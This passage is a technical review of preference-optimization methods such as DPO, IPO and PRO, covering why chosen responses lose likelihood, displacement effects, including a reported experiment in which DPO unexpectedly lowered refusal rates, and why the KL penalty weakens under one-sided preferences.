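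The infinite derivative is weaker evidence than it seems. When a probability is tiny, a given change in its logit barely changes the probability, which offsets the large derivative. The gradient formula shows that the loss always pushes the two responses' log-probabilities equally hard in opposite directions, and the paper's appendix also reports that the gradients for individual tokens are of the same scale. The remaining claim, that the fall spreads through shared tokens, is about the network rather than the loss.

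The paper's toy experiment supports that claim. A small three-layer network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. Every prompt had one best response, which was always the chosen one, and two of the ten responses appeared in no comparison. Over 500 epochs, the chosen responses gained probability and then lost it, while the unseen ones gained. The chosen responses could not have declined if the logits had been independent, so the shared weights must have caused the decline.

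Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer a more specific mechanism, the squeezing effect. It arises from the softmax (the formula that turns logits into probabilities) when training pushes one option down by itself. A step of size s that lowers a token's log probability, log π, subtracts s(1 − π) from that token's logit. It also raises every other token's logit by s times that other token's own probability, so the most probable of the other tokens gets the largest increase.

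For example, take four possible next tokens and a single step of size 2.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.945 | 0.691 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.157 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.026 | 0.139 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.013 |

Lowering the probability of D frees only one percentage point, yet A gains more than fourteen, almost all of it from B and C, which nobody meant to suppress. Lowering the probability of A, the most likely option, raises all the others. Negative examples are therefore most disruptive when the model was already unlikely to produce them.

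DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which cancels the squeeze where both responses continue the same text, as in the table of independent logits. After the two texts diverge, the model is predicting tokens in a context that occurs only in the rejected response, so no push on the chosen response cancels the squeeze there. Shared weights can then carry the squeeze to similar contexts, including those in the chosen response.

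*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this effect to explain why both responses lose probability and why the "repeater phenomenon", in which a model gets stuck repeating itself, gets worse. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the effect to "easy negatives" whose gradients DPO's weight often fails to suppress. One reason is that the margin is measured relative to the reference policy, so every pair starts training with the same weight, β/2, even if the model would almost never have written the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) pushes the rejected response down less strongly and reports that this markedly reduces the squeezing.

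### Similar responses, opposite answers

Razin and colleagues found displacement when each response was a single token, so both responses in a pair were predicted from the same context. They used prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts.

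| Model | Preferred over | Probability of the preferred token, start to low point | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | No (with a leading space), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability that "Yes" lost went to other spellings of "yes". Razin and colleagues call such displacement benign. When the preferred and rejected tokens were close in meaning, much of the lost probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning, which they call catastrophic displacement. The preferred token also lost probability when they skipped SFT or used IPO. Long responses, conflicting examples and the SFT stage may contribute to displacement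 in other settings, but none is necessary.

Both responses can lose probability because of how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and a token's logit is the dot product of this vector and the token's own vector. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points in a similar direction.

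The effect appears even in one dimension. If "Never" is fixed at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, the direction from "Never" to "No" also leads toward "Yes". Moving the hidden embedding one unit in that direction changes the three logits by −2, −1 and +1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, a move of one unit gives 0.01, 0.53 and 0.46, and two units give 0.001, 0.13 and 0.86. "No" is then over a hundred times as probable as "Never", so the model fits the comparison very well, but it now usually answers "Yes".

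For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the chosen response, and H_l the same for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This has the same form as the condition for a fall, g_w · g_l > ‖g_w‖², with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter, which ignores most of the network, and it replaces varying coefficients with 1 because they are mostly positive in practice.

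Despite these simplifications, the score predicts displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and ran DPO separately on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, the chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and they gained probability at the lowest scores. Edit distance, which measures how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. Hidden embeddings in current models nearly always have positive products with each other, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms to the first part of the score. CHES may therefore partly measure a difference in length.

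### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse many harmful requests, and sampled two responses from each model to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled the responses. Refusals ranked above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Training on these pairs with DPO was meant only to make the models refuse more.

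Preference training made Gemma and Llama refuse much less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so these pairs resembled a preference for "No" over "Never". Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the drop was not due to a quirk in how the reward model ranked refusals.

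Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop in probability and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability, also prevented the drop but improved refusal rates less. Filtering seems to have helped by more than shrinking the training set, because the models also kept refusing when trained on a separate set of comparisons. That set consisted of responses from a variety of models, labelled by people, and training on it raised the probability of the chosen responses.

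Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates dropped after training on pairs of two compliant answers, just as they did after training on pairs of two refusals. The simplest explanation, that displacement only moves probability away from the kind of answer in the pair, does not fit this result, because training on two compliant answers should then have increased refusals. Their theory shows when the chosen response will lose probability, but they acknowledge that for responses of more than one token it is hard to say in general which other responses will gain it.

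### The part of the loss that could prevent a joint fall

These mechanisms could not lower both responses so easily if the loss penalized it. Guo and colleagues show that DPO has a term that would do so, if one could compute it over all responses. Their decomposition rests on a short identity. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the loss on a single comparison splits into

−log σ(βm) = −βm/2 + K(βm) + log 2,

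where K(z) is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(z). The first term pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with a force that never fades. The term K is a regularizer, smallest at a margin of zero, which increasingly cancels that force as the margin grows.

Only the first term depends on which response the rater preferred, so the regularizer could be computed on any pair of responses, labelled or not. If it were averaged over all possible pairs, it would be zero only when the policy equals the reference policy. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, where it depends only on the margin, like the rest of the loss. The loss therefore doesn't penalize a fall in both responses' probabilities that leaves the margin unchanged.

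Guo and colleagues prove that, with the full regularizer, any optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of all unseen responses by the same factor C. The factor is above C for responses that win more often than they lose and below C for those that lose more often. If a prompt has a single comparison, the chosen response has the largest factor, so its probability must rise for the probabilities to add up to one.

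Averaging over every pair of possible texts is infeasible, so their method, PRO, groups all unseen responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses, which can be computed without sampling. For language, this total is almost zero under both policies, so the hyper response's log-ratio stays near zero and serves as a fixed point of comparison. The regularizer then penalizes a labelled response for moving far from its reference probability, even if the other response in the pair moves with it. But PRO does not control how the remaining probability, nearly all of it, is divided among the unseen responses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that PRO does not distinguish between these responses, but consider this far less serious than the problem in DPO.

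When Pythia-6.9B was trained on a dialogue dataset at β = 0.1, responses became much longer under DPO and the win rate declined substantially, while under PRO both stayed about level. This suggests that anchoring the labelled responses helps to stabilise the policy's behaviour on other responses. Anchoring cannot be the only factor, because under KTO, which doesn't contrast two responses, the average length also grew from 114 to 236 and the win rate fell by 6.6 points.

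The advantage was smaller on Mistral-7B with UltraFeedback, where each method could use its best β. On AlpacaEval 2, PRO's length-corrected win rate was 20.2% against DPO's 18.4%, but its uncorrected win rate was slightly lower than DPO's. PRO scored 29.0% against 19.2% on a test of following precise instructions, while the two were within a point on a science quiz and a test of truthfulness. A well-chosen β thus avoids much of the damage, even though the loss still allows both responses to lose probability.

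### Is a fall to be expected anyway?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that chosen responses lose probability as a normal consequence of the policy moving away from the reference policy. If SFT has made the chosen responses typical of the reference policy, the average of log(π/π_ref) over them is roughly the negative of the forward KL. The forward KL starts at zero and becomes positive once the policy changes, so this average has to fall.

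In their summarization experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, and declined only later. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement. On this reading, the fall measures distance from the reference policy, and only an excessive fall indicates overoptimization.

The argument depends on the chosen responses being typical of the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives good and bad answers equally often, and raters comparing two of its samples always prefer a good answer to a bad one. Then three quarters of the chosen responses are good. If training raises the policy's share of good answers to 75%, the log-ratio averages −0.14 over the reference policy's responses but +0.13 over the chosen ones, so the chosen responses gain probability on average. If SFT on the chosen responses had first brought the reference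 policy to 75% good answers, the same share as in the chosen responses, then training to 90% would give the chosen responses an average log-ratio of −0.09.

In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the chosen responses gained probability when the two responses in each pair were sufficiently distinct, and lost probability in some models that had not been through SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* therefore goes too far when it summarizes an earlier version of the argument as showing that DPO "inevitably" lowers the likelihood of the chosen response.

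*3D-Properties* also shows that a fall in probability need not be harmful. The paper trained two Baichuan2 models on 5,826 pairs of solutions to math problems. The chosen solutions came from either Baichuan2-33B or the dataset's answers, and the rejected ones came from either Baichuan2-33B or a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the trained models on two sets of test problems. The table gives the changes in average log-probability per token and the share of answers with full marks.

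| Chosen / rejected solutions from | 13B: change in chosen / rejected | 13B: full marks (32.2% before DPO) | 33B: change in chosen / rejected | 33B: full marks (44.5% before DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 / −0.059 | 37.1% | −0.003 / −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 / −0.306 | 32.9% | +0.158 / −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 / −0.174 | 28.3% | +0.002 / −0.313 | 44.5% |
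| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 / −0.116 | 26.8% | +0.057 / −0.078 | 46.6% |

For both models, the chosen solutions lost probability only in the row with the best scores. A fall of 0.05 per token in log-probability makes a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less probable, yet the 13B model improved by almost five points. The model had evidently moved to other solutions that were at least as good.

*3D-Properties* emphasizes that the probability of the rejected solutions also fell most slowly in this row, and recommends slowing their decline in general. The evidence for this is limited, because the rows also differ in the quality and style of the solutions. Slowing the decline too much can evidently do harm as well. With β for the chosen response held at 0.1, lowering β for the rejected response improved the quality of generated poems at first, but quality got worse once that β fell below about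 0.08.

### The best likelihood is neither the highest nor the lowest

The widest comparison is by Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at six settings each. At regular intervals they measured the likelihood of held-out chosen responses and used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

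The best answers came from models that gave the chosen responses a middling likelihood. Neither raising that likelihood nor widening the gap to the rejected responses reliably improved the answers, and very wide gaps were associated with worse answers, especially for DPO and IPO after 1,000 steps. A curve with one bend always fits at least as well as a straight line, but here it fitted the relation between likelihood and quality with about a quarter less error, which is a substantial improvement. Adding an SFT term affected quality only where it changed the likelihood, and too high a likelihood could still reduce quality.

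Shi and colleagues explain this by a trade-off. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood recalled facts better on two question-answering benchmarks, while models that gave them a lower likelihood wrote more varied text, which seemed to help with open-ended prompts up to a point. The evidence is mainly a correlation across training runs, and changing the loss or its settings alters much besides this likelihood. The judge was also a reward model, though training had not optimized against it. Still, the result agrees with the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, in which quality also peaked after the likelihood of the chosen responses had fallen somewhat.

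### Where the probability goes

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain why a fall can be beneficial. The best possible answer to a prompt is rarely in the dataset. If the policy represents responses by shared features, and the comparisons show which features raters like, training can extrapolate, moving probability from both responses in the pair to unseen responses that have more of those features than the chosen one.

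Both responses in a pair can lose probability while the policy improves. Suppose each response has a helpfulness feature x, and training multiplies its probability by exp(θx) before normalizing. The rejected response has x = 0 and probability 0.5, the chosen one has x = 1 and probability 0.4, and an unseen, even more helpful one has x = 2 and probability 0.1. At θ = 1 the probabilities are 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32. At θ = 2 they are 0.06, 0.33 and 0.61. The chosen response is now less likely than it was before training, but the policy is better because the most helpful response has most of the probability.

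This is the same calculation as the one with "Never", "No" and "Yes". In both, the preferred response lies between the rejected response and an unseen one, and training shifts probability past the preferred response to the unseen one. Whether this helps depends on how good the unseen response is. If x measured length instead of helpfulness, and raters liked the chosen response for being somewhat fuller, the response with x = 2 might be rambling, and the same probabilities would mean the policy had got worse.

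Song and colleagues show that this kind of extrapolation works when the comparisons cover the relevant features well enough, and fails when the policy has no shared features to extrapolate from. In the table of independent logits, for instance, the unseen response's probability rose from 0.30 to 0.38, and it would have done so regardless of the response's quality. Shared parameters thus make it possible for the chosen response to lose probability, but they are also what can direct that probability to a better response.

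Whether this shift in probability helps or harms therefore depends on the quality of the responses that gain. That quality depends on whether the difference between chosen and rejected responses, as the model represents it, keeps pointing toward better answers as training continues. This is more likely when the two responses differ clearly in the quality that matters. In the refusal experiment, pairs of a refusal and a compliant answer tended to have low CHES scores, while pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers had high ones. It also depends on how far training goes, because a feature that correlates with quality among the compared responses may not do so beyond them.

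Developers can't tell which of these is happening from the likelihood of the chosen response, since it falls in both cases. Shi and colleagues suggest watching the model's next-token probabilities instead. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, a measure of how evenly probability is spread among them, first rose and then fell, often peaking at about the same time as quality. Entropy would be expected to fall if squeezing had begun to concentrate probability on a few tokens. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens together lost probability to less likely ones, and quality again suffered. Neither the entropy nor the total probability of the ten tokens depends on what the tokens mean, so a model that has switched from a confident "No" to an equally confident "Yes" has the same entropy as before. Developers have to sample the model's responses and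 read them to detect that change.

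## Why does the KL penalty lose force when preferences are nearly one-sided?

In RLHF, the KL penalty limits how far a policy moves past the responses in its comparisons. The policy settles where a further gain in reward no longer outweighs the penalty for diverging further from the reference policy. DPO is meant to keep this balance through β. Azar and colleagues, who devised IPO, argue that the balance fails when nearly all raters agree, because the reward that DPO fits then grows without limit. They extend the argument to data in which raters only seem to agree because each pair has a single label, as is common in preference datasets.

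### One objective with a free choice in it

Let p(y ≻ y′) be the share of raters who prefer y to y′, and let π_data again be the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Azar and colleagues define the Ψ-preference optimization objective, or ΨPO, as maximizing

E_{y∼π, y′∼π_data}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. The policy writes a response y, the data supply an opponent y′, and Ψ converts y's chance of winning into a reward. Averaging over opponents gives each response a fixed score,

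g(y) = E_{y′∼π_data}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))].

The objective is therefore the RLHF objective with g in place of the reward r, and its solution has the same form as before:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z.

DPO and RLHF correspond to choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, and normalizing by Z cancels the constant. So if the Bradley–Terry model holds, all three objectives have the same optimal policy.

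Log-odds are a strange measure of how much better one response is than another. Raising a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. The objective rewards both improvements equally, although the second changes the choice of only one rater in 300. As the chance approaches 100%, the log-odds go to infinity.

### A reward without a ceiling

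If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and a share p of raters prefers the first, the optimal policy makes the first (p/(1 − p))^(1/β) times as probable as the second. At β = 1, this ratio is 4 for a preference of 0.8, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. At β = 0.1, a more common setting for language models, these ratios are raised to the tenth power, so even a preference of 0.8 gives a ratio of about a million to one.

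The KL penalty loses force because it has a maximum and the reward difference does not. If the reference gives two responses with equal probability, the KL divergence from it is largest when the policy always gives the same response, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is therefore at most 0.69β. The reward difference is 1.4 at a preference of 0.8 and 6.9 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the preference approaches 1. A developer who knew the preference could compensate by raising β. For example, when the preference rises from 0.8 to 0.999, keeping the policy's odds of giving the first response at 4 to 1 takes a β of about 5 instead of 1. But if every rater prefers the first response, the optimal policy never gives the second one, whatever the value of β.

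Training should sometimes eliminate a response that nobody prefers, such as a wrong answer to a sum, but agreement among raters does not measure how much better the preferred response is. If two summaries differ only in that one has a spelling mistake, every rater may choose the other, even though the summary with the mistake is nearly as good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this unanimity implies an infinite difference in reward.

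### One label per pair

The problem is worse with real data, which contain a few labels per pair instead of the true share of raters who prefer each response. With one label per pair, the observed preference is either 0 or 1. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer the first response. A single label favours it four times out of five, and the DPO loss for that pair is then lowest when the second response has zero probability. Otherwise, the loss is lowest when the first response has zero probability, even though most raters prefer it.

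Collecting more labels for each pair reduces the problem slowly. If each rater has an 80% chance of choosing the first response, five raters will all choose it about 33% of the time (0.8^5), and ten raters will do so about 11% of the time. When all the raters choose it, the policy that best fits their labels doesn't depend on β, although the policy that fits the true preference does.

This analysis treats each pair as a separate problem, whereas a language model fits all its pairs with the same weights. If the model cannot usefully distinguish two prompts, opposite labels on them act like conflicting labels on a single pair and keep the margin finite. Tang and colleagues compare the situation to logistic regression, a standard statistical method with the same loss. When some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly, logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling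 up those weights always lowers the loss. A network with billions of weights can probably fit 92,000 labels, including mistaken ones, if it trains long enough. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less from this problem because developers in practice underfit the reward model.

### From win rates to a target margin

Azar and colleagues conclude that Ψ should be bounded. The simplest bounded choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which gives IPO its name. The score g(y) is then the average win rate of y against responses from the data. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no two responses can differ in score by more than 1. Taking the ratio of the optimal probabilities of two responses gives the optimal margin between them,

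m*(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/β.

If the win rates were known, one could train a policy by minimizing the squared difference between its margin m and m*. But a dataset has only a label I for each pair, which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′. For any particular pair, this label is a poor estimate of the difference in win rates, g(y) − g(y′). For example, if two responses have equal win rates and raters are evenly split between them, the difference is 0 but I averages ½.

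Azar and colleagues show that the label can still be used because its errors cancel over the whole distribution of pairs. When the two squared losses are expanded, the only policy-dependent term that could differ is the average of m times either I or g(y) − g(y′). The margin m is d(y) − d(y′), where d is again log(π/π_ref). In the average of mI, d(y) is multiplied by the chance that y wins, g(y), and d(y′) by the chance that y′ loses, 1 − g(y′). Since both responses come from the same distribution, the total is the average of d(y)(2g(y) − 1). The average of m(g(y) − g(y′)) is equal to this, because responses drawn from π_data win half their comparisons with each other.

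Each recorded comparison can be read in two orders, as y_w against y_l with label 1, or as y_l against y_w with label 0. Using both gives

½[(m − 1/β)² + m²] = (m − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²),

where m is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss with its target of 1/(2β), halfway between the targets for the two orders.

The cancellation works only if the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution. Many datasets are built differently, for example by pairing a correct textbook solution with a model's failed attempt. One can still minimize the IPO loss on such data, but the derivation no longer shows that the result maximizes win rate minus the KL penalty.

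If two responses appear equally often in the data, their win rates differ by p − ½, so the optimal ratio is exp((p − ½)/β). The table compares this with the DPO ratio when the reference policy gives both responses the same probability.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.0 million | 1.35 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9 × 10^19 | 1.63 | 134 |
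| 0.999 | 999 | 10^30 | 1.65 | 147 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 1.65 | 148 |

Under IPO, even a certain preference gives a ratio of only exp(1/(2β)). Part of the contrast with DPO is scale, since the same β restrains IPO more. Setting β = 0.216 for IPO gives a ratio of 4 at a preference of 0.8, the same as DPO at β = 1. For a certain preference, IPO's ratio is then 10, while DPO's is infinite. IPO's real advantage is that its optimum changes little when a preference goes from strong to unanimous. Small samples produce this kind of error. If five raters all choose the first response when four to one would have been typical, IPO's ratio at β = 0.1 goes from 20 to 148. However, IPO does not correct mistaken labels. At the same β, a single wrong label on an isolated pair makes the worse response 148 times as probable as the better one.

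The IPO loss is also easy to solve exactly for a simple class of policies. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, a 2024 paper on serving several groups of raters at once, considers log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a normalizing constant. IPO then becomes ordinary linear regression. If each row of a matrix X holds the feature differences between a chosen response and a rejected one, the best change in the weights, counting from those of the reference policy, is

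(1/(2β)) (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ1,

where 1 is a column of ones. In this formula, β affects only how far the weights move. Doubling it halves the change and leaves the direction the same. If the comparisons favour a misleading feature such as length, a larger β reduces the policy's shift toward longer responses, along with every other shift, in equal proportion. The formula also requires XᵀX to have an inverse, so it fails when some combination of features never differs between the two responses in a pair. In that case the regression has many solutions, as the null space of Q already implied for policies in general.

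### Experiments with three and four responses

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a few responses without a prompt. Each response had its own logit, and the reference policy was uniform. In the first experiment, the dataset contained three comparisons: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained for 18,000 steps with nine comparisons per step, so each comparison came up about 54,000 times, and they repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO put all the probability on a at every β they tried. IPO spread it more evenly when β was large.

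IPO's three target margins cannot all be met, because margins of 1/(2β) between a and b and between b and c add up to 1/β between a and c, twice the target for that pair. The best compromise is a margin of 1/(3β) between neighbours and 2/(3β) between a and c. At β = 1 the probabilities are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At β = 0.1 they are 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001, which is nearly as one-sided as DPO's solution. So IPO makes β effective again, but developers still have to choose a large enough value.

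The second experiment concerned a response that never wins. Azar and colleagues consider this case less disruptive than the first but far more common, because a small dataset inevitably contains many responses that were compared once and lost. They report that DPO drives the probability of such a response to zero at every β, while under IPO it falls only gradually as β gets smaller. The dataset as printed cannot produce this result, because it contains only two comparisons, in which a beats b and b beats a. The logit of c, the response that never wins, therefore receives no gradient, and nothing drives its probability to zero.

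Adding a third comparison, in which b beats c, would produce the reported pattern and match the paper's description of a and c as never compared. The DPO loss is then lowest when a, b and c have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for any β. Under IPO, c still has a probability of 0.23 at β = 1 and 0.003 at β = 0.1. The conclusion therefore holds despite the apparent misprint, although IPO has its own problems with rarely sampled responses, as the next section explains.

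The last experiment used four responses, with preferences between them that no set of rewards could reproduce. The first response beat the second 99% of the time but lost to each of the other two 75% of the time. The fourth beat each of its rivals 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference, which the log-odds inflate.

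That explanation is doubtful. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks responses by their total wins. The fourth response wins an average of 2.25 of its three comparisons and the first wins 1.49, so the exact minimum of the DPO loss also ranks the fourth response first. The log-odds version of ΨPO gives the same ranking. DPO must have chosen the first response for another reason, such as uneven sampling of the pairs or incomplete training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against DPO, though the argument about unanimous preferences does not depend on it.

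Tang and colleagues extended the comparison to six loss functions. When preferences were deterministic, the squared loss, the hinge loss and a truncated squared loss all kept the policy closer to the reference. The logistic loss and two others that approach zero gradually were more likely to end in a deterministic policy. The outcome therefore depends on the shape of the loss at large margins, and IPO's squared loss is one of several that remove the infinite optimum. The hinge loss constrains the margin less than the squared loss does, because every margin of 1/β or more minimizes it. Training that starts from the reference stops when the margin reaches 1/β, unless other comparisons push it higher.

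### The ratio is bounded, but the total is not

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum, the policy that maximizes win rate minus the KL penalty. The loss is a sum of squares that depends on the logits only through their differences. If any two responses can be paired for comparison, the only change that preserves all these differences is adding the same constant to every logit, which does not change the policy.

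The proof requires π_data to give positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce; otherwise, the minimum is not unique. An appendix to the paper shows this with an example similar to the earlier one, where the IPO loss was zero even though an unseen response had 99.9% of the probability.

The theorem is about the loss averaged over the entire distribution, but training minimizes the average over a finite sample. Developers often sample the comparisons from the reference policy itself, which formally satisfies the theorem's condition, but a sample of 92,000 pairs still omits practically every response that policy could produce.

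Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that IPO, like DPO, does not constrain the total probability of the two responses in a pair. They conclude that the KL penalty fails in both methods whenever the comparisons don't fully determine the policy, which they think is almost always. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, written by a team that included some of IPO's inventors, describes the squared loss as discouraging changes in the probability ratios between paired responses, and infers that it regularizes the policy as a whole. The description is accurate, but the loss regularizes the whole policy only if the pairs connect every response that the policy might give.

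Jiang and colleagues therefore propose a separate penalty, adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference policy's training data. Up to a constant, this approximates a forward KL penalty. Unlike the IPO loss, the penalty increases when the policy moves probability away from typical reference responses, even if every margin stays the same. It goes to infinity as the probability of any such response goes to zero.

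Azar et al. and Jiang et al. thus address different failures. A finite margin target keeps the ratio within a pair from going to infinity, but no margin target can determine the pair's total probability. In the tree experiment, the compared sequences lost much of their probability when the recurrent network was trained with IPO, despite IPO's finite target.

### Does IPO hold up better in language models?

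Rafailov and colleagues relate IPO's lower KL and milder decline in the Pythia experiments to the theoretical case for IPO. The SLiC result complicates that interpretation, because SLiC behaved like DPO even though its loss stopped pushing the margin up at the same finite value as IPO's. If the infinite optimum were the main cause of the decline, SLiC should have behaved like IPO.

This could be because IPO corrects pairs that overshoot the target, or because its pull weakens in proportion to the distance left to the target, while SLiC pulls at full strength all the way. Either way, a finite target does not seem to be enough to prevent overoptimization. IPO's squared loss reduces it, but the smaller Pythia models still got worse under IPO.

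In Tang and colleagues' summarization experiments, all the losses reached a similar peak, but their best values of β differed considerably. This suggests that IPO's benefit is mostly a greater tolerance for a badly chosen β or a long training run. A developer who has the resources to tune DPO may gain little by switching to IPO.

In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide a comparison that does not rely on a judge model, because a program can check every answer. Their task generalizes the 24 game. The model receives N numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach K. For example, it can reach 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6 by computing 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8 and 8 × 3 = 24. They trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture. After SFT, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% of puzzles whose combination of N and K was new to it.

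They then trained the model for two epochs on 86,000 comparisons between a correct solution from the SFT data and one of the model's own failed attempts. DPO needed a larger β to stay stable and avoid overfitting on the familiar types, and even at its best β it did not beat the SFT model on the unfamiliar ones. IPO beat the SFT model on the familiar types and gave similar results across the values of β they tried. The paper is inconsistent about IPO's results on the unfamiliar types. According to the text, IPO improved performance, but according to the results caption, neither method improved generalization.

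Azar and colleagues' argument fits this task unusually well because a correct solution is always preferred to an incorrect one. The task also shows a limit of the argument, since driving the probability of a wrong solution to zero is desirable here, and so an extreme ratio between the two responses cannot be harmful in itself. The harm must come from how the same updates affect other solutions.

Another possible reason for IPO's steadiness across values of β is that none of the runs came close to its target. When the target is still far away, changing β mainly rescales IPO's gradient, and common optimizers such as Adam largely undo such rescaling. Training lasted only about 1,340 updates at a low learning rate, so this is possible, but checking it would require measuring the margins. The model is also tiny by current standards, and arithmetic puzzles differ a good deal from open-ended writing.

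### One target for every pair

IPO replaces an infinite target with a finite one that is the same for every comparison. Rho (2025) objects in *Margin Adaptive DPO* that the loss on any pair is lowest when βm = ½, regardless of how much better the chosen response is. In Bradley–Terry terms, βm is the modelled difference in reward, and a difference of ½ means that 62% of raters would prefer the chosen response. The target is 2.5 times the true difference in reward if the actual share is 55%, and about a sixth of it if the share is 95%. Rho therefore considers IPO too conservative on informative examples.

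The criticism fully applies to isolated pairs with a single label each, but it is weaker when the model fits many similar pairs together. If 55% of the labels on similar pairs favour one kind of response and 45% favour the other, minimizing a squared loss gives the average margin, 0.05/β instead of 0.5/β. The uniform target therefore does the most damage when the model has enough capacity to fit each label separately, which is also when DPO overfits most.

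Rho's alternative first trains a reward model to estimate how strong each preference is. It then weights the DPO loss so that the policy learns a larger difference than the reward model estimated for close pairs and a smaller one for obvious pairs. On the TL;DR summarization data, a 7B model trained this way beat models trained with DPO, IPO and a DPO variant that adjusts β for each batch, at every sampling temperature tested. These are one researcher's results for his own method, and they do not isolate the effect of IPO's uniform target. The method also needs the explicit reward model that direct preference objectives were designed to avoid.

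A fixed margin has another drawback when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), IPO adds 1/(2β) to the reference policy's log-ratio between the two responses. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response 1,000 times as probable as the chosen one. At β = 0.1, a perfect fit to the IPO loss improves the chosen response's relative odds by a factor of 148, which still leaves the rejected response nearly seven times as probable. For IPO to rank every pair correctly, 1/(2β) has to exceed the reference's largest log-ratio in favour of a rejected response anywhere in the dataset. A β that small allows very large ratios on all the other pairs.

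How much this matters is debatable, because the probability of one exact text is weak evidence of the quality of what a model usually writes. A long response can be less probable than a short one because it has more tokens. Still, the example shows that limiting how far training can shift the relative probabilities of a pair of responses also limits how much of the reference policy's bad behaviour training can correct.

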